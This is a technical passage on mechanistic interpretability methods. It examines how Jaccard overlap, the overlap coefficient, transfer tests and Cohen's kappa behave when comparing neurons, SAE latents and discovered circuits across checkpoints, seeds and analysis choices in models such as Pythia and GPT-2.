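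For example, suppose that only four of the 1,024 heads in each of their models score above zero, and that the two groups of four have no head in common. To complete a top ten, the software must choose six of the 1,020 heads tied at zero. If it always takes the lowest-numbered ones, it adds the same six to both sets and J is 6/14, or 0.43. If it chooses at random, J is almost always 0. Repeating the selection on one checkpoint would not expose this problem if the software uses a fixed rule, because it would return the same heads every time, but breaking the ties at random would.

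### Sets of unequal size

As with brain maps of different sizes, J between two checkpoints cannot exceed the smaller set's size divided by the larger's.

If an early checkpoint uses 1,000 neurons for a task and a later one uses only 200 of them, J is 200/1,000, or 0.2, the highest value these set sizes allow. Two sets of 600 that share 200 neurons also have a J of 0.2, although each has 400 neurons that the other lacks. The overlap coefficient, which divides the size of the intersection by the size of the smaller set, distinguishes the two cases. It is 1 for the nested sets and 200/600, or 0.33, for the equal-sized sets.

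Two fractions together show whether the set shrank or grew: the fraction of early neurons that remain at the later checkpoint, and the fraction of later neurons that were already in the early set. In the nested example, these are 20% and 100%. If the set had grown from 200 to 1,000 neurons instead, they would be 100% and 20%, but J and the overlap coefficient would be unchanged.

The coefficient also favours large sets. Its chance value is the larger set's share of all the neurons, so a set that contains 90% of a network will include about 90% of any small random set. Senthil Kumar's results show the effect on a smaller scale, for the task of naming the person who receives something. If a sentence mentions John and Mary and then breaks off as John hands over a drink, for example, the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier researchers had documented a circuit of 26 heads for this task.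 Senthil Kumar's method trains a model to perform the task with a smaller circuit, which had 24 heads, 17 of them with documented roles. A comparable circuit from the unmodified model had 61 heads, 25 of them with documented roles.

If the documented heads are the original 26, the overlap coefficient with the original is higher for the larger circuit (25/26, or 0.96) than for the smaller one (17/24, or 0.71). J is lower for the larger circuit (25/62, or 0.40) than for the smaller one (17/33, or 0.52), because the larger circuit's 36 other heads enlarge the union. Both rankings are valid, since the larger circuit includes more of the known heads but also more unknown ones.

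### A grammatical circuit that shrinks

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of measure matters. The study tracked the neurons that help a model choose "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", using one run of Pythia-1B and ten seeds of Pythia-410M. The models had learned the task by training step 2,000 of 143,000.

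At each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues ranked neurons by their estimated contribution to the correct verb when the model processed the subject. They kept the smallest top-ranked group that passed two tests. Replacing the group's activations with their averages had to remove at least half of the model's preference for the correct verb. Swapping in the activations from the sentence with the opposite subject had to move the preference at least halfway to the other verb. They tested only some sizes and interpolated between them, so the group sizes are estimates.

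The table gives the sizes for Pythia-1B, with J and its ceiling calculated from them.

| Steps compared | Set sizes | Shared | J | Highest possible J | Overlap coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 and 5,000 | 555 and 83 | 70 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| 5,000 and 8,000 | 83 and 42 | 40 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| 8,000 and 18,000 | 42 and 21 | 21 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 18,000 and 50,000 | 21 and 41 | 20 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
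| 50,000 and 143,000 | 41 and 31 | 29 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.94 |

J alone suggests that the model kept replacing its neurons. The overlap coefficient shows that it mostly dropped some and kept the rest, with one expansion between steps 18,000 and 50,000. Chance cannot explain the nesting, because random sets of 555 and 83 drawn from Pythia-1B's 131,072 MLP neurons would share 0.35 neurons on average, compared with the 70 observed.

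Unequal set sizes can even make J rise as checkpoints get further apart. Of the 21 neurons at step 18,000, 18 were in the final set of 31, for a J of 18/34, or 0.53. That is higher than the 0.50 between steps 8,000 and 18,000, although the interval is more than twelve times as long. The overlap coefficient falls, as expected, from 1.00 to 0.86. A plot of J against separation should therefore also give the set sizes, or use the same number of top-ranked neurons at every checkpoint.

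Eight of the ten Pythia-410M seeds followed a similar course. Their sets shrank from 345–766 neurons at step 2,000 to 6–58 at the end. In all eight, at least 92% of the smaller set was in the larger one when comparing steps 50,000 and 143,000. Nesting was weaker between steps 2,000 and 5,000, with only 43–73% of the smaller set in the larger. Some sets also grew again. Seed 2 went from 23 neurons at step 50,000 to 48 at the end but kept all 23, and seed 9 grew from 24 to 36 and then to 58.

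The other two seeds, 3 and 4, had sudden rises in prediction error during training, and *PolyPythias* had already identified them as outliers. Seed 3 had 12 neurons in its set at step 50,000 and 30 at the end, with none in common. Seed 4's set grew from 35 neurons to 255 and kept one of the original 35. Seed 4 also lost much of its ability at the task and had to relearn it, but seed 3's performance did not decline. Each neuron keeps its number throughout a run, so a J near 0 here means that the two sets contain almost entirely different neurons.

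Jaccard overlap (J) can make one run look more stable than another because its activation sets are closer in size. Between steps 2,000 and 5,000, J was 0.17 for seed 4, whose sets had 446 and 357 members, and 0.13 for seed 0, whose sets had 766 and 152. But only 33% of seed 4's smaller set was in its larger one, compared with 71% for seed 0.

The attention heads that carry the subject's number to the verb changed more than the neurons did. In Pythia-1B, the five most important heads at step 2,000 and the five at the end have three in common, for a J of 0.43. One of those three, head 7 of layer 15, was the most important at step 2,000, but its score (the smaller of its results on the two tests) fell from 49% to 4%. The most important head at the end scored 67% and was not in the top five at step 2,000. Head 7 of layer 15 still counts as shared in J because it remained in the top five.

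### How long the SAEs trained

Latents in different SAEs share a history only if the researcher arranges it, and the overlap between SAE seeds changes during training. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* measures this on Pythia-70M with SAEs of 16,384 latents. Six runs differed in both initial weights and data order, and two more shared their initial weights but differed in data order. A latent counted as matched if its decoder direction had an absolute cosine similarity above 0.9 with that of at least one latent in the other SAE.

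Between independent seeds, the match rate rose with training and reached 19.8% after 200 million activations. The pair with the same initial weights had identical latents before training, and its match rate fell to 30.0% by the same point as the different data orders made the latents diverge. The shared initialization still seemed to matter, though this comparison rests on a single pair.

A match rate at one training length cannot show whether the latents are still converging or drifting apart. Two SAEs that start from the same weights may have a high match rate early in training only because they have not yet moved far from those weights. A low rate between SAEs with different starting weights may mean that they need more training. Paulo and Belrose found that longer training raised the overlap between seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that disagreement often comes from SAEs learning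 different directions within a shared region of activation space, in which case more training may not remove all of it.

The match rate between seeds depends on the number of different activations as well as the number of training steps. When the SAEs in the Pythia-70M study trained repeatedly on a sample of only 12,288 activations, for about 33 million presentations, the match rate was below 0.01%. A smaller SAE with 2,048 latents had a match rate of 0.3% on such a sample, but 30.7% after about 101 million activations from the full stream.

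At the later of the two layers studied, when a latent with a close match in another seed was active, its match was active on the same token 84% of the time, compared with 8% when the tokens were shuffled. For sets of equal size, 84% corresponds to a J of about 0.72. This figure covers only latents with close matches, so J for the full active-unit sets can still be low.

### Following features through pretraining

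To track SAE latents while a language model trains, researchers need a way to match latents between checkpoints. If they train a separate SAE with a new seed on each checkpoint, both changes in the model and differences between seeds can lower the overlap. The baseline is the overlap between two SAEs trained with different seeds on the same checkpoint. If J is 0.2 both between checkpoints and between seeds on the same checkpoint, the result is no evidence that the model changed.

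Using one SAE for every checkpoint keeps the numbering of latents fixed, but the SAE may fit some checkpoints badly. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) point out in *Crosscoding Through Time* that an ordinary SAE learns a mapping specific to its training activations, so it cannot separate what two checkpoints share from what is unique to each. For example, a feature might give a latent a score of 5, above the latent's threshold of 3. If further training turns the feature's direction by 60 degrees, the score falls to 2.5 and the latent stops firing, even though the model represents the feature as strongly as before.

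Xu and colleagues found that such drift is common. Latent directions often kept changing after the latents' meanings had settled, and stabilised only late in training. A researcher who finds a low J with one SAE should therefore check its reconstruction error at both checkpoints, then repeat the comparison with an SAE trained on the other checkpoint. A low J is better evidence that the model changed if both SAEs reconstruct both checkpoints well.

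Xu and colleagues' method, SAE-Track, trains an SAE for each checkpoint, starting from the weights of the previous checkpoint's SAE. Each latent keeps its index throughout the series, but its direction can change as the model trains. In Pythia-410M, they found that latents for single tokens were present from the beginning, while latents for broader concepts formed gradually. Some latents kept their meaning, some changed meaning, and others became meaningful after first looking like noise.

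The inherited weights that make this tracking possible also make latents more likely to stay similar across the series, as the shared start did for the pair of SAEs. Xu and colleagues concluded from further experiments that the latents' convergence was not merely an artefact of the method. A researcher reporting J from such a series could also train a second series from another seed and check which of the lasting latents appear in both.

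A set of inputs can also link checkpoints. For each latent, Xu and colleagues took the tokens that activated it most strongly at the final checkpoint, then measured how similar the model's activations on those tokens were at earlier checkpoints. They compared this with the similarity among random tokens. The similarity generally rose gradually during training. Part of the rise could come from choosing the tokens at the final checkpoint, since that selects for tokens that look alike there. Choosing them at a middle checkpoint and measuring similarity at both earlier and later checkpoints would test for this.

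Bayazit and colleagues used crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for several checkpoints at once. For each token, a crosscoder combines the activations from all the checkpoints into a single list of latent activations f. It then reconstructs each checkpoint's activations from that list with a separate decoder:

f = ReLU(Σ W_enc,c x_c + b_enc)

x̂_c = W_dec,c f + b_dec,c.

Here c is the checkpoint, x_c is its activations, and the sum covers all the checkpoints. Correspondence is built in, since latent 500 is the same entry of f for every checkpoint. But there is only one active-unit set for each token, so a researcher can't compute J between the checkpoints' active sets from f. The information about change is in the decoders. For two checkpoints, the relative decoder norm is

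‖W_dec,2‖ / (‖W_dec,1‖ + ‖W_dec,2‖),

calculated for one latent at a time. It is near 0 if the latent contributes only to the first checkpoint, near 1 if it contributes only to the second, and 0.5 if its decoder vectors are equally long in both. To obtain a J, the researcher would have to choose a cut-off for when a latent belongs to a checkpoint, which brings back the problem of thresholds.

Bayazit and colleagues also calculated how each latent's effect on a grammar task was divided among checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens, a latent for the word fragment "-ists" had shares of 0.45, 0.41 and 0.14, so its importance faded. A latent for prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. A latent for "man" had shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46, so it mattered early and late but hardly at all in between. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints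 would have missed that drop.

They chose checkpoints where the model's accuracy or activations had changed a lot. This is a sensible way to find features that appear or disappear, but overlap between these checkpoints would underestimate the model's stability over a typical interval of the same length.

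## Testing whether the sets do the same work

To test whether two sets of units affect the model's output in the same way, a researcher has to change their activations and measure the effect.

### Keeping, removing and transferring a set

The researcher needs a task with a checkable answer, such as choosing "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". They pair each prompt with a corrupted version that has a different answer, such as "The key to the cabinet". They then run the network on both prompts and save the activations from the corrupted one.

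To test whether a set of units is enough for the task, the researcher keeps the set's activations from the original prompt and replaces all others with activations from the corrupted prompt. To test whether the network needs the set, the researcher replaces only the set's activations. In a transfer test, the researcher selects a set under one condition, such as prompts with rare words, and checks whether it is enough under another.

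Testing a set by keeping only its units can give a different result from testing it by removing them. Suppose a network has two routes to an answer that share no units, so J is 0, and either route is sufficient. Keeping either route alone gives full accuracy. Removing either one alone does not reduce accuracy, because the other still works. A researcher who ran only the removal test would conclude that neither route matters.

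Removing components is more informative when the researcher also checks a task that the removal should not affect. Sheng and Fu did this with their models of logical proofs. They found the components that a model used for proofs combining several rules but not for proofs using one of those rules alone. In a model with 75% of its weights at zero, removing these components lowered accuracy on the combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task. Accuracy on the single-rule proofs stayed at 99.5% or more, so in this case the difference between the two sets corresponded to a difference in function.

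### Circuits as sets of connections

A circuit can be a set of connections instead of components. A connection links an attention head or feedforward layer in a language model to an earlier one whose output it can take as input. Pythia-70M has 1,324 connections and Pythia-1.4B has 80,581.

The ACDC algorithm tests the connections one at a time. It replaces what a connection carries with the value from the corrupted prompt, and deletes the connection if the output changes by less than a threshold τ. The remaining connections form the circuit. Like an active-unit set, a circuit is a set that depends on a threshold, so J applies in the same way. Circuits from the same model need no matching.

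The order of testing can also change which circuit ACDC returns. In the network with two sufficient routes, ACDC can delete the first route it tests, because the second still works. It then has to keep the second. Two runs on the same network that start with different routes would return circuits with a J of 0.

### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether circuits with different connections do different work. Each input contained five words, a target word, ten distractors and then the first five words again, and the model had to produce the target. The rule is the same for any words, so the researchers could vary word frequency without changing the task.

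They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the models' training data. The most common words in a band were about 3.5 times as frequent as the rarest, and all four bands had the same mix of word lengths. A fifth condition, the control, drew words from all the bands in proportion to their frequency. The researchers ran ACDC on three fresh data sets for each condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. In the models above 70M, every circuit kept at least 80% of its model's accuracy on the condition it came from. Removing any of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to almost zero.

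| Model | Connections kept | J, same band | J, different bands | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band, and the difference was statistically reliable in every model. But most of the disagreement was already present between circuits from the same band. In Pythia-1.4B, drawing a new sample of words from the same band lowered J to 0.385. That model's same-band and cross-band scores are both still far above the chance value for circuits of this size, about 0.014.

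The circuits nevertheless transferred well. Their average accuracy was only two or three percentage points lower on other conditions than on their own. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that circuits with a J as low as 0.37 produce equivalent outputs.

Calling the circuits "equivalent" is too strong for Pythia-1.4B. Circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the more common words, but circuits from the two more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer words. The researchers attribute the gap to size, because the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the connections in the others. This is evidence against a separate mechanism for rare words, but the circuits are not interchangeable, since a common-word circuit would get more than a quarter of the answers wrong on rare words.

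The last column of the table comes from a different test. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with a core of connections that appeared in all five conditions, added further connections from one band's circuit, and measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others:

transfer efficiency = average gain on other bands / gain on the same band.

In Pythia-1.4B, the gains were 0.733 and 0.756, for an efficiency of 97%. An equal number of random connections added only 0.01.

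In all five models, the gain from the added connections equals the whole difference in accuracy between the core and the complete circuit, so the researchers probably added everything outside the core. The paper describes the added connections as specific to one band, but they would then include connections shared by two, three or four conditions, which would probably help several bands. According to the paper's breakdown of the accuracy, connections that appeared in only one condition contributed almost nothing.

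Relaxing the definition of the core gives stronger evidence for a common mechanism. Connections found in all five conditions recovered 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70M, but only 14% in Pythia-1.4B. Connections found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70M. A working set common to most conditions can therefore exist even when J is low between any two circuits.

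These results depend on keeping only the listed connections. Many studies instead keep every outgoing connection from any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. That rule raises the accuracy of Pythia-1.4B's strict core from about 0.12 to 0.97, making a badly incomplete circuit look almost perfect.

### Whether the transfer test could find a difference

To check that their method could detect a real difference in function, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on a cue at the start of the prompt, the model had to either copy the token that had followed a given token earlier, or ignore the prompt and give an answer memorised in training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, removing most of the attention heads spoiled the copying but not the memorised answers, and removing the corresponding feedforward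 layers did the opposite. These six models therefore relied on different parts for the two rules.

Circuits for the same rule had an average J of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had a J of 0.211, compared with 0.141 expected from their sizes. Their accuracy on the other rule was 0.577, compared with 0.5 for guessing between the two rules' answers. Transfer efficiency was −0.056, so the extra shared connections did not help with the other rule.

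The paper also found that J and transfer were nearly uncorrelated within each Pythia model. But nearly all of those circuits transferred well, and J varied little within a model, so there was little variation to correlate. In the control, where the computations differed, J and transfer fell together. The near-zero correlation therefore shows that J is a poor guide among circuits that all work, not that J never carries information about function.

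The transfer test could miss small effects. It had an 80% chance of detecting an own-band accuracy advantage of 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model, or roughly one to three answers in a hundred. Bayat Makou and colleagues found advantages of 0.016 to 0.029, significant in all five models. They attribute these to using corrupted activations as replacements, since the advantage vanished when they used zeros instead.

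That explanation is uncertain. When the researchers used zeros, adding the extra connections raised the three largest models' accuracy by at most 0.004, so there was almost no gain in which an advantage could appear. When they used average activations instead, the advantage was not statistically significant, but it was 0.05 to 0.07 in those three models, larger than in the original test. A slight specialisation by word frequency remains possible.

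The researchers repeated the main comparisons on the choice between "is" and "are". Jaccard overlap between bands ranged from 0.54 to 0.84, transfer efficiency was 94–99%, and only one of the five models showed a significant own-band advantage.

### Thousands of circuits from one model

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the analysis while keeping the model (GPT-2 small) and the task (naming the person who receives something) fixed. Mahale tried combinations of seven choices, including how to score connections, what to substitute for removed activations, how to corrupt the prompts and how to measure performance, with every option taken from published work. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the chosen performance threshold.

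The average J between these circuits was 0.14, and the median was 0.04. The average is about 45 times the J expected by chance for two circuits of 200 connections, the median size. But the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and based on the number of circuits of each size, one circuit was at least 25 times as large as the other in 47% of pairs. J could not exceed 0.04 in those pairs, even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one. Differences in size therefore explain much of the very low median.

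Mahale measured stability mainly by comparing short statements about the circuits, rather than by J. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a statement, of the kind a company might file with a regulator, about whether early, middle or late layers dominated and how large the circuit was. The statements differed in 73% of pairs. With circuit size held constant, they differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 42% for random circuits of the same sizes. The discovered circuits were more stable than the size-matched random ones, but the advantage came from circuits of up to 200 connections. Random circuits with 1,000 or more connections are a poor baseline because they touch every component and all yield the same statement.

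To compare function, Mahale recorded which prompts each circuit answered correctly. Two circuits agreed, by both being right or both being wrong, on 60% of prompts. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for the agreement expected from the circuits' accuracies alone:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.015, which implies an expected agreement of about 59.7%. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable and presents this as an answer to Bayat Makou and colleagues.

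The kappa does not support such a strong conclusion. A third of the circuits had only ten connections, and average accuracy at the low end was 0.51. If an answer counts as correct when the right name outscores the wrong one, 0.51 is about chance level, and two circuits with random answers will have a kappa near 0 regardless of their connections.

Kappa is also hard to interpret for accurate circuits. Suppose two circuits each answer 95 of 100 prompts correctly and make their five mistakes on different prompts. They agree on 90 prompts, slightly fewer than the 90.5 expected by chance, so κ is −0.05. This value depends on whether a few errors coincide and doesn't show how the circuits produced the 90 correct answers they share.

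### How far the two studies conflict

| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | Word frequency and the sample of words | Analysis settings, prompt wording and the sample of prompts |
| What stayed fixed | The task and the discovery method | The model and the task |
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| Measure of function | Accuracy on other conditions | Agreement on individual prompts beyond chance |
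| Main functional result | Accuracy two or three points lower on other conditions | κ = 0.015 |

The measurements conflict less than the conclusions. Bayat Makou and colleagues also compared circuits on individual prompts and found that they agreed on 78–93% of prompts in the models above 70M. Those models' circuits had average accuracies of 0.88 to 0.96. Two circuits with accuracy p and independent errors agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 79% when p is 0.88 and 92% when p is 0.96. The observed agreement is about what independent errors would produce, so kappa may be close to 0 for the Pythia circuits as well.

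The studies differ mostly in their standard for calling two circuits functionally the same. Bayat Makou and colleagues accept similar accuracy across conditions, while Mahale also requires success on the same prompts. Their samples also differ, in that nearly all the Pythia circuits performed the task well and many of the GPT-2 circuits did not.

A researcher could check for noise by testing one accurate circuit twice, with different random corruptions, and calculating kappa between the two sets of answers. If this kappa is close to 0, the test is too noisy to identify a circuit by its errors. If it is close to 1, a low kappa between two equally accurate circuits would mean that they really succeed on different prompts.

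### How much comes from finite data

Circuit discovery usually averages each connection's effect over a sample of prompts, so some disagreement between circuits is sampling error. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) found that in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect across prompts was often about half its mean. When they used a faster gradient-based approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

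If the standard deviation equals the mean, the standard error is 10% of the mean for an average over 100 prompts and 1% for an average over 10,000. A connection whose true effect is within one standard error of the cut-off can easily end up in one circuit but not another.

Méloux and colleagues then changed the data and repeated the whole discovery process on three tasks and three models. Circuit error is the fraction of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

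| Change to the data | Average J | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling one data set with replacement | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New data sets from the same generator | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

The gap between the first two rows is surprising because, for an average, resampling with replacement should produce about as much variation as drawing new data sets of the same size. Differences in sample size may explain it. The last row covers fewer tasks because the researchers did not paraphrase the prompts for subject–verb agreement. The table shows that sampling contributes to instability, but it does not give a single figure for the share that more data would remove.

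Changing the method while keeping the data fixed could reduce J much further. In one Llama model, J between a circuit and the reference circuit fell to 0.071 when the task was to name a recipient. The two circuits had nine and six connections and shared one. The nine-connection circuit also disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts, so this comparison is weak evidence about how many good explanations exist. When the task required a later year than the one in the prompt, J fell to 0.086 between circuits of 10 and 28 connections, which shared three. Both matched the model on about 80% of prompts, so they are a better example of different circuits performing similarly.

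Méloux and colleagues distinguish such instability from non-identifiability, in which even unlimited data would not single out one circuit. Instability is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if J averages more than 0.8 over at least 100 resampled data sets. A fixed threshold needs a limit on circuit size, because random circuits that each keep 90% of the connections would also pass.

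Better scoring can remove some of the noise without more data. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) compared a standard gradient method, EAP-IG, with their own, CEAP. Both methods move gradually from the corrupted prompt to the original and record at each step how sensitive the output is to an activation. EAP-IG multiplies the average sensitivity by the activation's total change, whereas CEAP multiplies the sensitivity at each step by the activation's change in that step, then adds the products.

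Suppose the sensitivity is 4 in the first of two steps and 1 in the second, while the activation stays at 0 in the first step and rises to 1 in the second. EAP-IG gives a score of 2.5 because it counts the high sensitivity from the first step, when the activation wasn't changing. CEAP gives 4 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. Across samples of 1,000 prompts drawn from about 10,000, CEAP's circuits had a J at least as high as EAP-IG's and reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well.

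Adding prompts will not help if the model uses different circuits for different prompts. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups according to the prompt's template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. The J of 0.799 for paraphrased prompts was calculated from circuits averaged over whole data sets, so the two results can both hold. Low overlap alone does not establish that the two groups compute the answer differently, and a researcher would have to transfer circuits from one template to the other to find out.

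In Mahale's study, the choice of which prompts to sample had little effect on the final statements. Fixing the prompt sample reduced the rate of disagreement only from 73.2% to 73.1%, whereas fixing the performance metric reduced it to 59.4%. Finite data is a source of low J, but the analyst's choices had far more influence in that study.

### Removing matched latents

For SAEs, the equivalent question is whether a latent and its match from another seed have the same effect on the model. Li tested this in DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn an image into a list of vectors. Li removed a latent's contribution at one layer, let the later layers run, and recorded the change δ in the network's output. Li then did the same with the matching latent from another SAE, to obtain δ′. The output error is

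ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²,

where the sums run over images. It is 0 if the two removals have identical effects and 1 if the second has no effect. A pair passed if ε was at most 0.25. A second effect in the right direction but half the size would just pass.

Each of three settings had five SAEs and 2,560 matched pairs. The pass rate was 12% at layer 6 of DINOv2, 41% at layer 11 of SigLIP, and 70% at layer 11 of DINOv2 with a dictionary half the size. None of 3,200 pairs passed in any setting when the second SAE had random decoder directions, and none of 1,536 passed when Li shuffled the matches.

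Every pair that passed had a cosine above 0.7 for both its encoder and its decoder directions, but meeting this standard did not guarantee a pass. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs that met it failed. Replacing the single match with up to eight latents hardly changed the number of passes, so splitting explains few of the failures.

A cheaper check compares what the two latents add at the layer itself, without running the rest of the network. With decoder directions of length 1, the error there is

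1 + r² − 2rcρ.

Here c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the activation similarity defined earlier for matching, and r is the ratio of the latents' overall activation sizes. If two latents point in the same direction and fire with the same constant strength on equally many image patches, then c and r are both 1, and ρ is the Dice coefficient of their firing sets. In this case, an error of at most 0.25 requires a Dice coefficient of at least 0.875, or a J of at least 0.78.

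With the same limit of 0.25, this check wrongly predicted the output result for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule based on encoder and decoder cosines. One wrong prediction persisted on a new set of images. That pair had an error of 0.178 at the layer but 0.451 at the output, so the later layers had magnified a small difference.

### Similar reconstruction from different latents

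An SAE can work well as a whole even if few of its latents recur, as Ghosh and colleagues found with their 5-million-token SAE. For 67% of its latents, the encoder and decoder matchings chose the same partner in the 500-million-token reference. Most latents therefore had an identifiable nearest partner but weren't close to it, with an average decoder cosine of only 0.454.

Such a partner may have quite a different meaning. In another SAE from the study, which used a ReLU, a latent for medical words was paired with one for mathematical expressions and code.

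The result also depends on the functional test. Some tests removed selected latents to make the model forget a subject. Unlike reconstruction, their results varied widely with the amount of data and the type of SAE, and did not improve steadily. Good reconstruction is evidence about the whole dictionary, so it cannot support a claim about a particular latent. That claim needs a test like Li's.

Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of data as well as the seed. In two of their three example pairs, the matched latents have the same index number, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same initial weights. If they did, the agreement between independent seeds would probably be even lower.

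### Different computations with the same output

Functional tests compare outputs on a limited set of inputs, and different computations can agree on all of them. For example, the small transformers either copied a token from the prompt or recalled a memorised answer. If the token to be copied had matched the memorised answer in every test prompt, circuits for the two rules would have produced the same outputs. Bayat Makou and colleagues could tell the circuits apart because the two rules gave different answers on their prompts.

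Exchanging internal states is a stricter test than comparing outputs, but it has a similar limit. In the Pythia models above 70M, the researchers replaced the state at the last word of one prompt with the state from a second prompt. The model then gave the second prompt's target at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same frequency band. These figures come from the layer where the exchange worked best, layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M. That late in the network, the state may already contain the answer. The exchange shows that the model stores answers for rare and common words in compatible forms, but earlier layers could have computed those answers in different ways.

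The circuits also record only whether the model needs a connection, not at which word it uses the connection or which features pass along it. Two frequency bands could share a connection in these circuits and still use it differently.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found one internal difference between rare and common words. They read the model's provisional prediction after each layer and noted when it settled on the final one. This happened 61–72% of the way through the network for common words and 78–90% for rare words. The delay appeared in both the full models and the extracted circuits, and they could not identify its cause.
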